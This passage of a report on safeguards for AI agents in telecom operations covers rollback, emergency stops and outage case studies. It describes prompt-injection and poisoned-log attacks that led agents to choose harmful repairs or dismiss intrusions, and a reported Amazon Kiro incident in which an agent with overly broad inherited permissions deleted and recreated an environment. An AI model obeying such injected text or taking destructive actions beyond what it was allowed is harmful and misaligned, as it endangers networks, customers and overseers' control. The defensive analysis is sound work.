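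Not every device offers a confirmed commit. On Nokia routers, it is unavailable if the operator disables the candidate configuration. The executor can check for it at login and refuse risky changes if it is missing. Changes that span several routers are harder because each router has its own timer. If confirmations reach only three of five routers, the other two revert, leaving the network with a mixture of old and new settings. Validation before execution should cover those mixtures.

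### Rollback triggers and test results

Once a change is permanent, the operator needs a saved copy of the old configuration and a rule for restoring it. The rule can use the same health measures as a staged rollout, over a longer period. Bilal and colleagues recommend measuring how many harmful changes trigger a rollback, how many harmless ones do, how many rollbacks finish, and how long recovery takes. In their hypothetical example, a system reverses 18 of 20 harmful changes and 2 of 20 harmless ones. With only 20 harmful changes tested, the true share it would reverse could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

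Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested a system of agents that repairs cloud services and can undo its own failed attempts. Before each attempt, it records the state of the service and a severity score,

*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the *w* terms are weights. The agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the score is higher afterwards, an undo program reverses the commands, starting with the last. The system refuses any command that it can't undo, or replaces it. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

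The team gave the system 13 faults in emulated cloud services, using GPT-4o:

| Arrangement | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) |
| Repeated attempts, each starting from the restored state | 9 (69.2%) |

The test is small and the model is old, but the gap suggests that a failed repair often leaves a system harder to fix. Undoing failed repairs can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer.

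The score's guarantee compares only the states before and after an attempt. In one of the team's examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 during a failed repair and returns to 15 after the undo, but customers would still experience the temporary increase. The guarantee also assumes that undo works perfectly and that only one agent makes changes at a time, which is rarely true of a telecom network.

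Other evidence on rollback is sparse. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to embodied agents, which control physical machines. When conditions changed after an upgrade, rollback succeeded 79.6% of the time. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's live network. He reports that a small percentage of attempts triggered automatic rollback and that all of those recovered in time, but he gives no counts. Malik works for Microsoft's Azure networking group, and no outsider has checked the result. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found 27 that dealt with rollback, and none measured how often recovery succeeded.

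An operator therefore has to measure its own rollbacks. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that rollback procedures be tested and cover software versions and stored data as well as settings. An old configuration may not work with a database that an upgrade has converted to a new format.

### Speed limits and the emergency stop

The damage from a repeated mistake depends on how fast the agent works. If it changes *v* cells a minute, the number it changes before it stops is

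*D* = *v* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂),

where *t*₁ is the time taken to notice the problem and *t*₂ the time taken to halt the agent. If these are ten minutes and two minutes, an agent that changes 50 cells a minute will reach 600 cells. At five a minute, it will reach 60.

Malik's system limits how often agents can act and how many devices they can affect at once. It also has circuit breakers that automatically reduce an agent's authority. If repairs for one kind of incident fail too often, the agent drops to a lower level of autonomy for that kind. If failures rise across all kinds of incident, the whole system can switch to only giving advice.

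An emergency stop is for cases these limits don't catch. Both the engineer on duty, without asking permission, and an automatic monitor should be able to trigger it. The stop can't depend on the agent, because an agent that has misread a fault won't detect a reason to stop, one stuck in a loop may never process the stop message, and one under an attacker's control may ignore it. An outage may also have cut the agent off from the model it runs on.

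The stop therefore belongs in the executor and the login system. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for repairing cloud services, follows a similar principle. Its agents can propose only seven kinds of action, and a small separate program checks each one before it runs, so safety doesn't depend on trusting the agent. For a telecom network, the stop could work like this:

1. The executor refuses every new command, including those already in its queue.
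2. An administrator blocks the executor's account and then ends its open sessions. Enns and colleagues warn that ending a session isn't enough, because the user may log in again first. They suggest removing the user from the central login server, but note that this doesn't help where devices accept stored keys.
3. Devices reverse any unconfirmed change when its session ends. For changes with "persist", an engineer has to send the cancel message, so the operations centre needs its own copy of each token.
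4. Staff decide whether to finish or reverse any other work in progress. Freezing a repair halfway can be dangerous, for example if the old link is already off and the new one isn't on yet.

A stop message may also fail to arrive, so the executor can require a fresh permit from the operations centre every minute and refuse commands without one. Regular drills on the live system would show whether the stop works and give a realistic figure for *t*₂.

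### Separate management access

The Facebook and Rogers outages showed that engineers need a way to reach equipment without using the network they are repairing. Operators call this out-of-band access. Typically, a small computer at each major site connects to the routers' maintenance ports and reaches the operations centre over another company's line.

The separate path needs its own power supply, address lookup and login system. Otherwise, an engineer could reach the site but be unable to log in because the server that checks her password is on the failed network. Building separate paths to thousands of cell sites would be expensive, so an operator might build them only for the core and regional hubs and rely on confirmed commits elsewhere.

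The agent should have no account on the separate network. If it had one, a single mistake could disable both networks. Staff should avoid changing both networks on the same night, and should use the separate one often enough to know that it works.

### What rollback can't restore

Rollback restores settings, but it can't undo what happened while the wrong ones were in force. In February 2024, a configuration error disconnected every device on AT&T's US mobile network. According to Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), the outage blocked more than 92 million voice calls and more than 25,000 attempts to reach 911.

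Restoring the settings may not restore service right away. AT&T took close to two hours to reverse the change, but full recovery took at least 12 hours because reconnecting phones overwhelmed the systems that register them (Urgent Communications, *FCC report outlines cause of AT&T’s February outage, impact on FirstNet*).

The Japanese operator KDDI took even longer to recover in July 2022. A wrong router setting interrupted traffic for about 15 minutes, according to BTW Media, and reversing it didn't end the outage. KDDI's *The July 2 Communication Failure and Our Response* (2022) explains that a flood of registration requests had congested the voice equipment and subscriber databases across the country. Japan's communications ministry, MIC, put the disruption at 61 hours and 25 minutes and estimated that it affected voice service for about 23 million people. In slides for the ministry, *通信障害における周知広報の課題*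 (2022), KDDI acknowledged that it had no established procedure for recovering from such complex congestion.

A simple model shows why the surge can last so long. If *B* phones are waiting to register, the system can handle *c* requests a second, and *a* new requests arrive each second, clearing the backlog takes

*T* = *B* / (*c* − *a*) seconds.

If ten million phones are waiting, capacity is 5,000 requests a second and 2,000 new requests arrive each second, clearing the backlog takes about 56 minutes. But phones that fail to register try again, and if their retries push the rate of new requests, *a*, up to 5,000 a second, the backlog never clears. A rollback plan should therefore bring areas back one at a time and limit how many phones can register at once.

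Rollback can also erase other people's work. If an agent changes a router at 2:00, an engineer repairs a different fault on it at 2:04, and the router returns at 2:10 to its configuration from before the agent's change, the engineer's repair is lost. Enns and colleagues strongly recommend locking the configuration during a confirmed commit to prevent this, but the lock would also keep the engineer out for ten minutes. For later rollbacks, it is safer to reverse only the settings that the agent changed, and only if they still have the values it gave them. If someone has changed them since, a person should decide whether to reverse them. A draft from the IETF, the body that maintains NETCONF, would give each client a private candidate configuration so that it commits only its own changes.

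Restoring a saved configuration cannot undo actions outside the network, such as sending a repair crew to the wrong site. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) pairs each such action with a compensating one where possible, such as cancelling the work order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached outside services. It also cites tests in which restoring an agent to an earlier point led to a double payment. A network agent restored this way might likewise send a second crew or restart the same base station twice. To prevent this, the executor should keep its own record of completed actions and check it before repeating one.

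Some commands cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a configuration, and in power grids and factories the damage can be physical. An operator should list these commands before giving an agent any access, and either keep them off the whitelist or require human approval every time, whatever their risk score.

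## What happens when the agent is given false data or hidden instructions?

An operations agent reads material that outsiders can influence, and it has privileges that those outsiders lack. Customers write fault tickets, phones and other companies' equipment send messages that end up in logs, and many employees can edit the manuals. An attacker who gets the agent to issue a command by changing any of this text doesn't need a password for the network. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its privileges.

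Earlier AI programs in radio networks took fixed sets of numbers as input, so attackers had little room to hide text. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) points out that a language-model agent also reads free text from system logs, suppliers' interfaces and information phones send about themselves. If agents in the radio network, the transport links and the core use the same protocol to exchange information, a successful attack on one could spread to the others.

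### Three kinds of deception

| Type | Example | Why it is hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A fault ticket contains a sentence telling the agent to switch off a cell | The model receives the ticket and the operator's instructions as one stream of text |
| Poisoned document | Someone edits a repair manual so that it recommends a harmful setting | The document can mislead every agent that looks it up until someone corrects it |
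| Falsified measurement | A compromised base station reports no traffic on a busy cell | The report contains no suspicious text, and it can mislead ordinary software too |

Prompt injection works because a language model has no fixed boundary between instructions and data. The model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever be fixed as completely.

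Telephone networks also had this problem when they carried control signals on the same channel as voices, which let a caller send commands to a switch by whistling. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the problem ended when Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel.

A poisoned document lasts longer than a malicious ticket. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers models that look up documents before answering, notes that a planted document can affect many queries and sessions. Bilal and colleagues add that some planted documents make an agent refuse to continue, which can delay repair of a real fault.

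Falsified measurements are a particular concern for xApps, the applications that run on the faster radio controller. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) describes attacks that send false performance reports to this controller, which typically receives reports once a second, too often for human review. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of data in open radio networks, warns that false data can also enter an application's training set and leave a hidden trigger in the trained model.

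Stale readings or outdated documents, such as the wiki at Amazon, can cause the same damage without an attacker. Krentsel and colleagues describe a bug that made routers send some reports twice, with one copy showing that no packets had arrived. The control software therefore treated working connections as failed and stopped using them, which caused congestion.

### The AIOpsDoom study

Bilal and colleagues note that most evidence about attacks on agents comes from outside network and IT operations. One exception is *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on AIOps, the use of AI in IT operations. The team built an automated attack tool called AIOpsDoom. The attacker in the study is an outsider with no privileged access and no knowledge of how the agent works.

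The team ran three realistic cloud applications, none of which had a fault: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. The tool sent requests that caused errors, and the applications recorded some of their text in logs or other records. This text contained a false explanation for the errors and a harmful repair. The errors also set off the alarm that called in the agent, so the agent was investigating a real rise in errors when it found the attacker's explanation.

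The harmful repairs were installing software from an untrusted source, going back to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. The team tested two agent designs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, running each combination of application, design, model and repair five times. The agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 runs (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1).

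The team also tried ten cruder, standard prompt injections, such as text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and none worked. The agent recognised about half of these attempts as malicious. A false explanation is harder to recognise because the agent's job is to find an explanation. Two commercial or open-source programs for detecting prompt injection missed every false explanation, and a third, from a research group, missed 85%.

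The agents also made the false repairs more convincing. In one run, the attacker wrote that the web server was at fault, and the agent added the exact version of the server software, which it had looked up itself. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct.

Both models are now old, and the newer one resisted more often, so current agents may do better. The 90% measures only how often the agent chose the harmful repair. The main tests had no whitelist, validator or human reviewer that could have stopped that repair.

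### Removing outsiders' text from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes text written by outsiders before the agent reads the logs. It works in two stages:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the software sends a harmless marker through every public entry point it can find. It then searches the logs, measurements and request records for the marker, which shows where outsiders' text can appear, and builds a template for each type of entry.
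2. During operation, it replaces the text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers can still read the original.

AIOpsShield stopped every attack when the team repeated the tests. It also did little harm to ordinary work. On 12 types of task with no attack, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it.

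The defence depends on finding every entry point in the first stage, and on logs regular enough to fit a template. An operator would have to repeat the first stage after software upgrades, because a new version may log new fields. The defence doesn't cover poisoned manuals or a malicious tool that the agent uses. It would also be hard to apply to fault tickets, since the customer's description is often the most useful part. It can't detect a false number from a device the agent is supposed to trust.

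### Tests on network agents

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests prompt injection on network operations. Its 130 scenarios include tickets, alerts, logs, manuals and chat messages. Of the 80 attacks, half are open instructions to break the rules and half imitate something an engineer might believe, such as a manager's approval or an emergency notice. Three small models each chose one action per scenario, using simulated tools. The benchmark also includes ten legitimate changes, to test which defences would block useful work.

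| Defence | Unsafe actions, open attacks | Unsafe actions, disguised attacks | Legitimate changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% | 30 of 30 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model, without the untrusted text | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
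| Gate that reads only approval records | 0% | 0% | 30 of 30 |

Warnings and markers helped, but their effect depended heavily on the model. With markers, Llama 3.1 still took unsafe actions in about 1% of attacks and Qwen 2.5 in 49%. The second check's effect also depended on the model, so an operator can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work on another. The ban on changes didn't stop attacks that asked for confidential information about the network's layout, because the agent can read that information without changing anything.

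The gate ignores the ticket and any justification the agent writes for its proposal, so a fake approval in a ticket has no effect. It allows a configuration change only if a separate change-management system holds an approval for that tool, that device and that exact change, and the maintenance window is open. Otherwise it substitutes a harmless action, such as fetching logs.

The gate's perfect score is largely a result of the test's assumptions. Attackers could write anything in a ticket but couldn't alter the approval records. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can make wrong decisions if those records are compromised, out of date or incorrect. The scenarios were also invented and involved only one step, whereas a real agent could read the harmful text early in an investigation and act on it much later.

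This gate, like a tight whitelist, can block a new repair during an outage because no one has approved it yet. Someone then has to approve it, and that person may have read the same false log entry as the agent.

A gate on commands also can't help when the attacker wants the agent to do nothing. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested instructions hidden in logs that a model reads for security staff. Across all tasks, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with a simple prompt and 11.8% with the strongest defence. When the model's task was to recommend a response, a successful attack led it to advise that a confirmed intrusion needed no action. The equivalent in a telecom network would be an agent that dismisses a real alarm. Serious alarms should therefore reach staff directly, whatever the agent concludes.

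### Keeping instructions and data apart

Since the model can't enforce the boundary, David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do. He supports a rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads customers' tickets would then have no tools that change the network. It could pass a second agent a few fixed fields, such as the cell number, fault type and time. An attacker could still supply a false cell number, but couldn't pass on a paragraph of instructions.

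Lodha and colleagues convert device output into structured fields, which offers some of the same protection. They didn't test this against attacks, though, and a field such as a device's name can still hold text that an outsider chose.

Filters that search for malicious text are weaker, because attackers can keep rephrasing the same instruction, but a filter designed for one setting can still be useful. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes one that raised the share of attacks detected in security logs from 25.0% to 94.5%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless text. The team built its own set of attacks, so the filter may do worse against new ones. The system also limits the model to choosing from a fixed list of intentions, and separate software writes the command and checks every value in it.

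### Recording where evidence came from

A system can attach a source, an owner and a date to each piece of evidence, and refuse documents that nobody has reviewed or signed. This makes it harder to plant a false manual page, and it helps investigators find every decision that relied on one. Storing full copies of all the data would be expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping identifiers, digital fingerprints and labels that point to the original evidence.

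*PECR* (2026), which describes a design for ranking security weaknesses in company networks, points out that authentication proves who sent a report but not whether it is true. If an attacker takes over a genuine base station, its false traffic reports will carry a valid signature. An employee can also approve a manual page without noticing a harmful line in it.

### Comparing independent measurements

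Bilal and colleagues propose a check on whether different kinds of evidence agree:

consistent = 1 if *d*(*φ*ₘ, *φ*ₜ, *φ*ₗ) ≤ *δ*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *φ*ₘ, *φ*ₜ and *φ*ₗ summarise what the measurements, the records of individual requests and the logs each indicate about the network. The function *d* measures how much they disagree, and *δ* is the largest disagreement the operator accepts, set in advance using data known to be clean. If a base station reports no traffic on a cell but the core has records of 300 calls through that cell, the check fails. The system should then look for more evidence or reduce the agent's authority.

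Agreement between readings doesn't prove that they are true, because they can all depend on the same source. Suppose the agent's tool, the alarm system and the engineer's dashboard all show that a cell is working. If all three get their data from one collector, they amount to a single measurement, and anyone who controls the collector can falsify all three. *PECR* similarly points out that someone who controls the system that holds official records can make wrong views agree.

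CrossCheck partly avoids this problem, because the counters it compares belong to different routers. In simulations it raised no false alarms even when up to 30% of the routers' data was missing or corrupted. But it was designed to find bugs, which tend to produce mismatched values, and an attacker who controlled the routers being compared could make their values match.

Another approach is to look for unusual changes over time. The 2025 design for open radio networks includes an xApp that learns the normal pattern of performance reports and flags departures from it. An attacker who altered the readings slowly might stay within that pattern.

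Attackers can also use these checks to waste people's time. According to *PECR*, a valid source can send so many contradictory reports that analysts can't keep up. If every contradiction led to a request for human approval, an attacker could fill the reviewer's queue before sending the report that mattered.

### How false evidence passes the other safeguards

Suppose an attacker controls the collector that reports whether cells are working. The neighbouring cell that backs up cell 2 has failed, but the collector still reports it as working. At 2 a.m., the energy-saving agent proposes to switch off cell 2.

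| Safeguard | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelist | The agent may switch off cell 2 at this hour | Pass |
| Schema check | LOCKED is a permitted value | Pass |
| Coverage invariant | The neighbour appears to cover the same streets | Pass |
| Risk score | The command affects one cell, which seems to have a backup | Too low |
| Validators | The reported status supports the shutdown | They agree |
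| Human approval | The screen shows a working neighbour | Approval, unless the engineer knows about the failure |
| Rollback trigger | The collector reports normal service | No rollback |

The streets lose coverage even though every safeguard works as designed. Adding a fourth validator or a second reviewer wouldn't help if they relied on the same collector. A confirmed commit that depends on a test call would still turn cell 2 back on, as long as the call's result reached the monitor by a route that bypasses the collector.

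Some limits hold even when the measurements are false. The executor can count its own commands, so a limit of two shutdowns an hour doesn't depend on the collector's data. The limit wouldn't protect cell 2, but it would slow an attacker who tried to switch off a whole district.

Bilal and colleagues recommend testing agents on clean and manipulated versions of the same incidents, and measuring both how often attacks succeed and how often the defences block legitimate work. An operator could extend this to the whole chain of safeguards by falsifying one data source at a time on a test network. If falsifying one source changes the results of the invariant check, the validators and the rollback trigger all at once, at least one of them needs a different source.

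## What have real outages shown about these safeguards?

The best-documented failures of these safeguards did not involve language models. During routine work by staff at Facebook, Rogers and the Australian operator Optus, harmful commands passed the checks that should have stopped them. An agent's commands would face the same kinds of checks. Two later incidents at Amazon did involve agents, although the company disputes how much the agent contributed to the first.

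### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook's backbone network connects its data centres around the world. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, the system that manages the backbone sent a command meant to measure its available capacity. The command instead took down every connection in the backbone, according to *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM.

Facebook had an audit tool that checked such commands before they ran, but a bug in the tool let this one through. The company hasn't identified the command or the bug. Fred Cohen, a security consultant, told Communications of the ACM that all tools have bugs, so a command with such large effects needs more than one barrier.

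A cumulative limit on drained routers, like the limit on cells switched off at once, might have provided that barrier. The title of Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022), a talk by an engineer at Facebook's parent company Meta, suggests why. Staff routinely drain a router, moving traffic off it so that they can work on it, but doing this to every router at once is disastrous.

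An automatic response then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which other computers use to find its services, were still running but could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the internet routes to themselves. This makes sense when one site fails, but here all the name servers lost contact with the data centres at once, so nobody outside Facebook could find its services.

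Facebook's out-of-band access failed too, according to the company's explanation, quoted on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators. The loss of the name servers broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate. News reports also described engineers who couldn't get into the data centres.

The outage lasted about six hours and cost Facebook an estimated $60 million. In his talk a year later, Richard described how continuous testing of recovery tools and procedures had helped the company. A useful test of a separate management network would include switching off everything it is supposed to work without.

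### Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core, to tidy up the configuration files. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator CRTC, explains what followed.

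The filter had limited which routes passed from BGP into the protocol that Rogers's routers use among themselves. Without it, the distribution routers flooded the core with internet routes. The core routers ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes.

Rogers rated the first change in the upgrade as high risk and later ones as medium. Xona Partners confirms that an algorithm, which counted earlier successes in a change's favour, had reduced the rating to low by the sixth phase. Staff therefore didn't have to test the deletion in a laboratory, get approval from more senior people or give it extra scrutiny. The company's audit of the change didn't flag the mistake either.

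The earlier successes were weak evidence. Even if all the phases had been identical, a change with a 30% chance of failing would succeed five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The phases also differed, and Xona Partners considers this kind of routing change high risk regardless of earlier results. An operator could make the same mistake by giving an agent more autonomy after a run of successful changes. It should count only successes that involved the same kind of command on similar equipment.

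Rogers could have prevented the crash even with the filter gone by limiting how much routing data each core router would accept. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone rating the change correctly. Validation software might have missed the danger unless its invariants included a similar limit. The extra routes were genuine, so a model that ignored the routers' memory could still have found a path for all traffic.

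Rogers hadn't configured automatic rollback on its distribution routers. Like a confirmed commit, this feature undoes a change unless an engineer confirms it in time. Xona Partners found it unclear whether rollback would have helped, but it could have done so only if the engineer hadn't yet confirmed the change when the core began to fail.

More than 12 million Rogers customers lost service, and full recovery took about 26 hours. Many people couldn't call 911. Rogers's radio equipment stayed on while its core network was down, so most phones didn't switch to another operator for emergency calls. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 911 networks.

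Engineers couldn't reach the routers remotely because the management network depended on the failed core. Many of the engineers also used Rogers phones, so the company had to send SIM cards from other operators to its sites. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. Staff had made several changes that night, which made it hard to know which to reverse, and they focused on the wrong routers at first. An agent that makes dozens of changes a night could cause the same confusion unless the executor records exactly what it changed and when.

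Rogers handled one part of the recovery well by letting phones reconnect gradually, a lesson from its own outage in April 2021. This helped it avoid the kind of registration surge that had prolonged KDDI's outage a few days earlier.

Rogers has since set limits on routing data, built a separate management network, replaced the risk algorithm, and added laboratory tests and better automatic rollback. It also decided to separate the core networks for mobile and fixed-line customers, so that one failure can't disconnect both. According to the CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the measures addressed the cause of the outage. That conclusion relies on the review by Xona Partners, which drew mainly on Rogers's own answers and meetings with its staff.

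### Optus, September 2025

The Optus outage affected calls to 000, Australia's emergency number. Nokia, which runs network operations for Optus, was upgrading 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades succeeded. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, an engineer locked a gateway to isolate the sixteenth firewall, but nobody had diverted the emergency traffic. Ordinary calls quickly switched to another path, but most emergency calls failed.

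Kerry Schott led an independent review for the Optus board. A detailed account from the trade publication CommsDay, which the Australian telecommunications society TelSoc republished, shows how many safeguards failed:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Written procedure | Nokia chose a version from 2022 that didn't automatically divert traffic before the lock, although a newer one existed |
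| Peer review | Three reviews missed the omission |
| Risk rating of the change | Nokia rated it "no impact", so it bypassed a deeper engineering review |
| Risk rating of the equipment | Nobody had flagged the firewall as high risk, so a senior board didn't examine the work |
| Alarms | Nokia dismissed the first as a normal effect of the work, and nobody investigated the second |
| Tests after the change | Staff didn't notice that more calls were failing |
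| Monitoring | Figures for the whole country hid the failures in some states |

The three peer reviews added little, perhaps because all the reviewers checked the same faulty procedure. Someone with a map of how emergency calls travel through the network might have noticed the missing step. Monitoring only the national failure rate can also hide a serious regional outage. If the affected area makes 5% of a country's emergency calls and three quarters of those fail, the national rate rises by less than four percentage points.

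Five customers told Optus that day that they couldn't reach 000, but call-centre staff followed a script and didn't pass on the reports. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. It told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 p.m., about 14 hours after the lock, and this rollback restored service within minutes.

A test call through the affected gateway could have revealed the fault on the first night. To automate such calls, an operator would need to arrange them with the emergency service, because Australian rules require steps to minimise calls that aren't genuine.

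A phone that can't use its own operator's network should place an emergency call through any other available network. According to TelSoc, 66 of the 605 attempted calls connected this way and another 84 connected by a different path within Optus. The other 455, or 75%, failed. Schott's review pointed to a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 seconds to help certain Google phones retry after a failed call. During the outage, the shorter time seems to have made it harder for phones to switch networks. Optus has since restored the 600-second setting.

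The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review* reports that Schott linked two deaths to the outage and that Optus accepted all 21 of her recommendations. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations 1,005 times.

Schott blamed a lack of care and a failure to follow procedure. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a Surfing Complexity blog post about the review, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway followed the chosen, peer-reviewed procedure exactly. It also criticises Schott for not finding out why Nokia chose that procedure. Isolating the firewall was an attempt to be cautious, since none of the six previous upgrades of that type had involved it.

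The objection is convincing for the final step, but Schott had evidence of earlier carelessness. Some engineers missed planning meetings, and nobody escalated doubts about the plan. The final step matters most for agents, because an agent that followed approved procedures perfectly would also have locked the gateway. Restricting agents to approved procedures therefore protects customers only if someone has tested those procedures on the equipment involved.

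### Amazon's Kiro tool, December 2025

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, how much they are spending. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a problem without oversight. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, which says that the Financial Times relied on four sources. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says the outage lasted 13 hours.

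A second person should have had to approve the deletion. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon's AWS* reports that major changes normally needed approval from several people. But Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended, so it didn't need that approval for the deletion.

Amazon publicly rejected this account, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. According to Gizmodo, Amazon also told the Financial Times that AI tools were involved only by coincidence.

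One of the newspaper's sources said agents had caused at least two outages, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as affecting AWS, because Gizmodo notes that the second reported incident didn't affect any AWS service that customers use.

Amazon didn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted the environment, and it called the interruption "brief" without giving its length. No independent review has publicly settled either point. But in both accounts, the permissions in use were too broad. Amazon's remedies include mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would add the kind of second check that was reportedly missing.

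Amazon rightly says that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but an engineer fixing a small fault would probably hesitate before deleting a running system. Yang and colleagues found that many models use broader tools than a task needs. Excessive permissions that careful staff never use can therefore become dangerous when an agent inherits them.

Conventional automation caused a much larger outage at AWS two months before the Kiro incident. According to Engadget, it lasted 15 hours and disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. The Kiro incident is evidence about how permissions fail, but not about whether agents cause more outages than scripts.

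### Wrong advice from an outdated wiki

In a later incident in Amazon's retail business, an agent gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated wiki, and the engineer followed it. The agent needed no permission to change anything, so an action whitelist wouldn't have helped. Neither would the rule that a person must make the final decision, because the engineer had made it.

This case shows that a read-only assistant can still need guardrails, because its mistakes can reach a live system through a person. A date and a named owner on each wiki page could have warned the engineer, especially if the agent had shown them beside its advice. Operators should also run engineers' commands through the same validation as agents' commands. Otherwise, an engineer could enter a bad command that the gate would have blocked if the agent had sent it.

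### Telecom networks and the outages of November 2026

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a language-model agent disrupting a live telecom network. Recent outages with published explanations had other causes. Telecompaper's *Telstra outage exposed years of weaknesses in network timing, audit finds* traces the Australian operator's nationwide outage in July 2026 to a timing server in Melbourne that sent out a wrong date, which spread through the mobile core. iTnews' *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange* describes an outage at Optus attributed to failed hardware.

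The lack of confirmed outages caused by AI agents is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Few agents can execute commands on live networks, so they have had little opportunity to cause an outage. An agent's role in an outage could also go unnoticed. If the agent used an engineer's account, the device's log would show the engineer's name, and a short local fault might never lead to a public investigation.

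A series of outages in November 2026 led to speculation about AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Investigators have not attributed these outages to AI agents. The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and the US government said it had "zero" indication that the outages were connected or malicious.

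AI may still have contributed indirectly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that AI tools are finding many new security flaws, and that organisations are hurrying to patch these flaws before attackers can use them. Each patch changes a live system, so more patches mean more chances of a harmful change.

### The safeguard that failed in each case

Most of these incidents involved several failures. The table lists the main safeguard that could have stopped the harmful action before it took effect.

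| Case | Harmful action | Safeguard that failed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | A maintenance command disconnected the backbone | Validation before execution | The audit tool had a bug |
| Rogers, 2022 | Staff deleted a routing filter | Risk scoring | The algorithm lowered the rating after earlier phases succeeded |
| Optus, 2025 | An engineer locked a gateway without diverting emergency calls | Human review | Three reviews missed the missing step, and a "no impact" rating bypassed a deeper one |
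| Amazon Kiro, 2025 | The agent reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Permission limits and human approval | The permissions were too broad, so the action reportedly needed no second approval |
| Amazon retail, later incident | An engineer followed an agent's wrong advice | Checks on evidence and human judgement | The agent relied on an outdated wiki, and the engineer trusted its advice |

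## Do the same safeguards work for power grids and industrial plants?

Most of the safeguards also work for power grids and industrial plants, but rollback protects much less there because commands move physical equipment. If an agent switches a power line back on while a crew is repairing it, switching it off a second later won't help anyone who was touching it.

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, gives dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples of OT that can harm people or property.

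### Speed and independent protection

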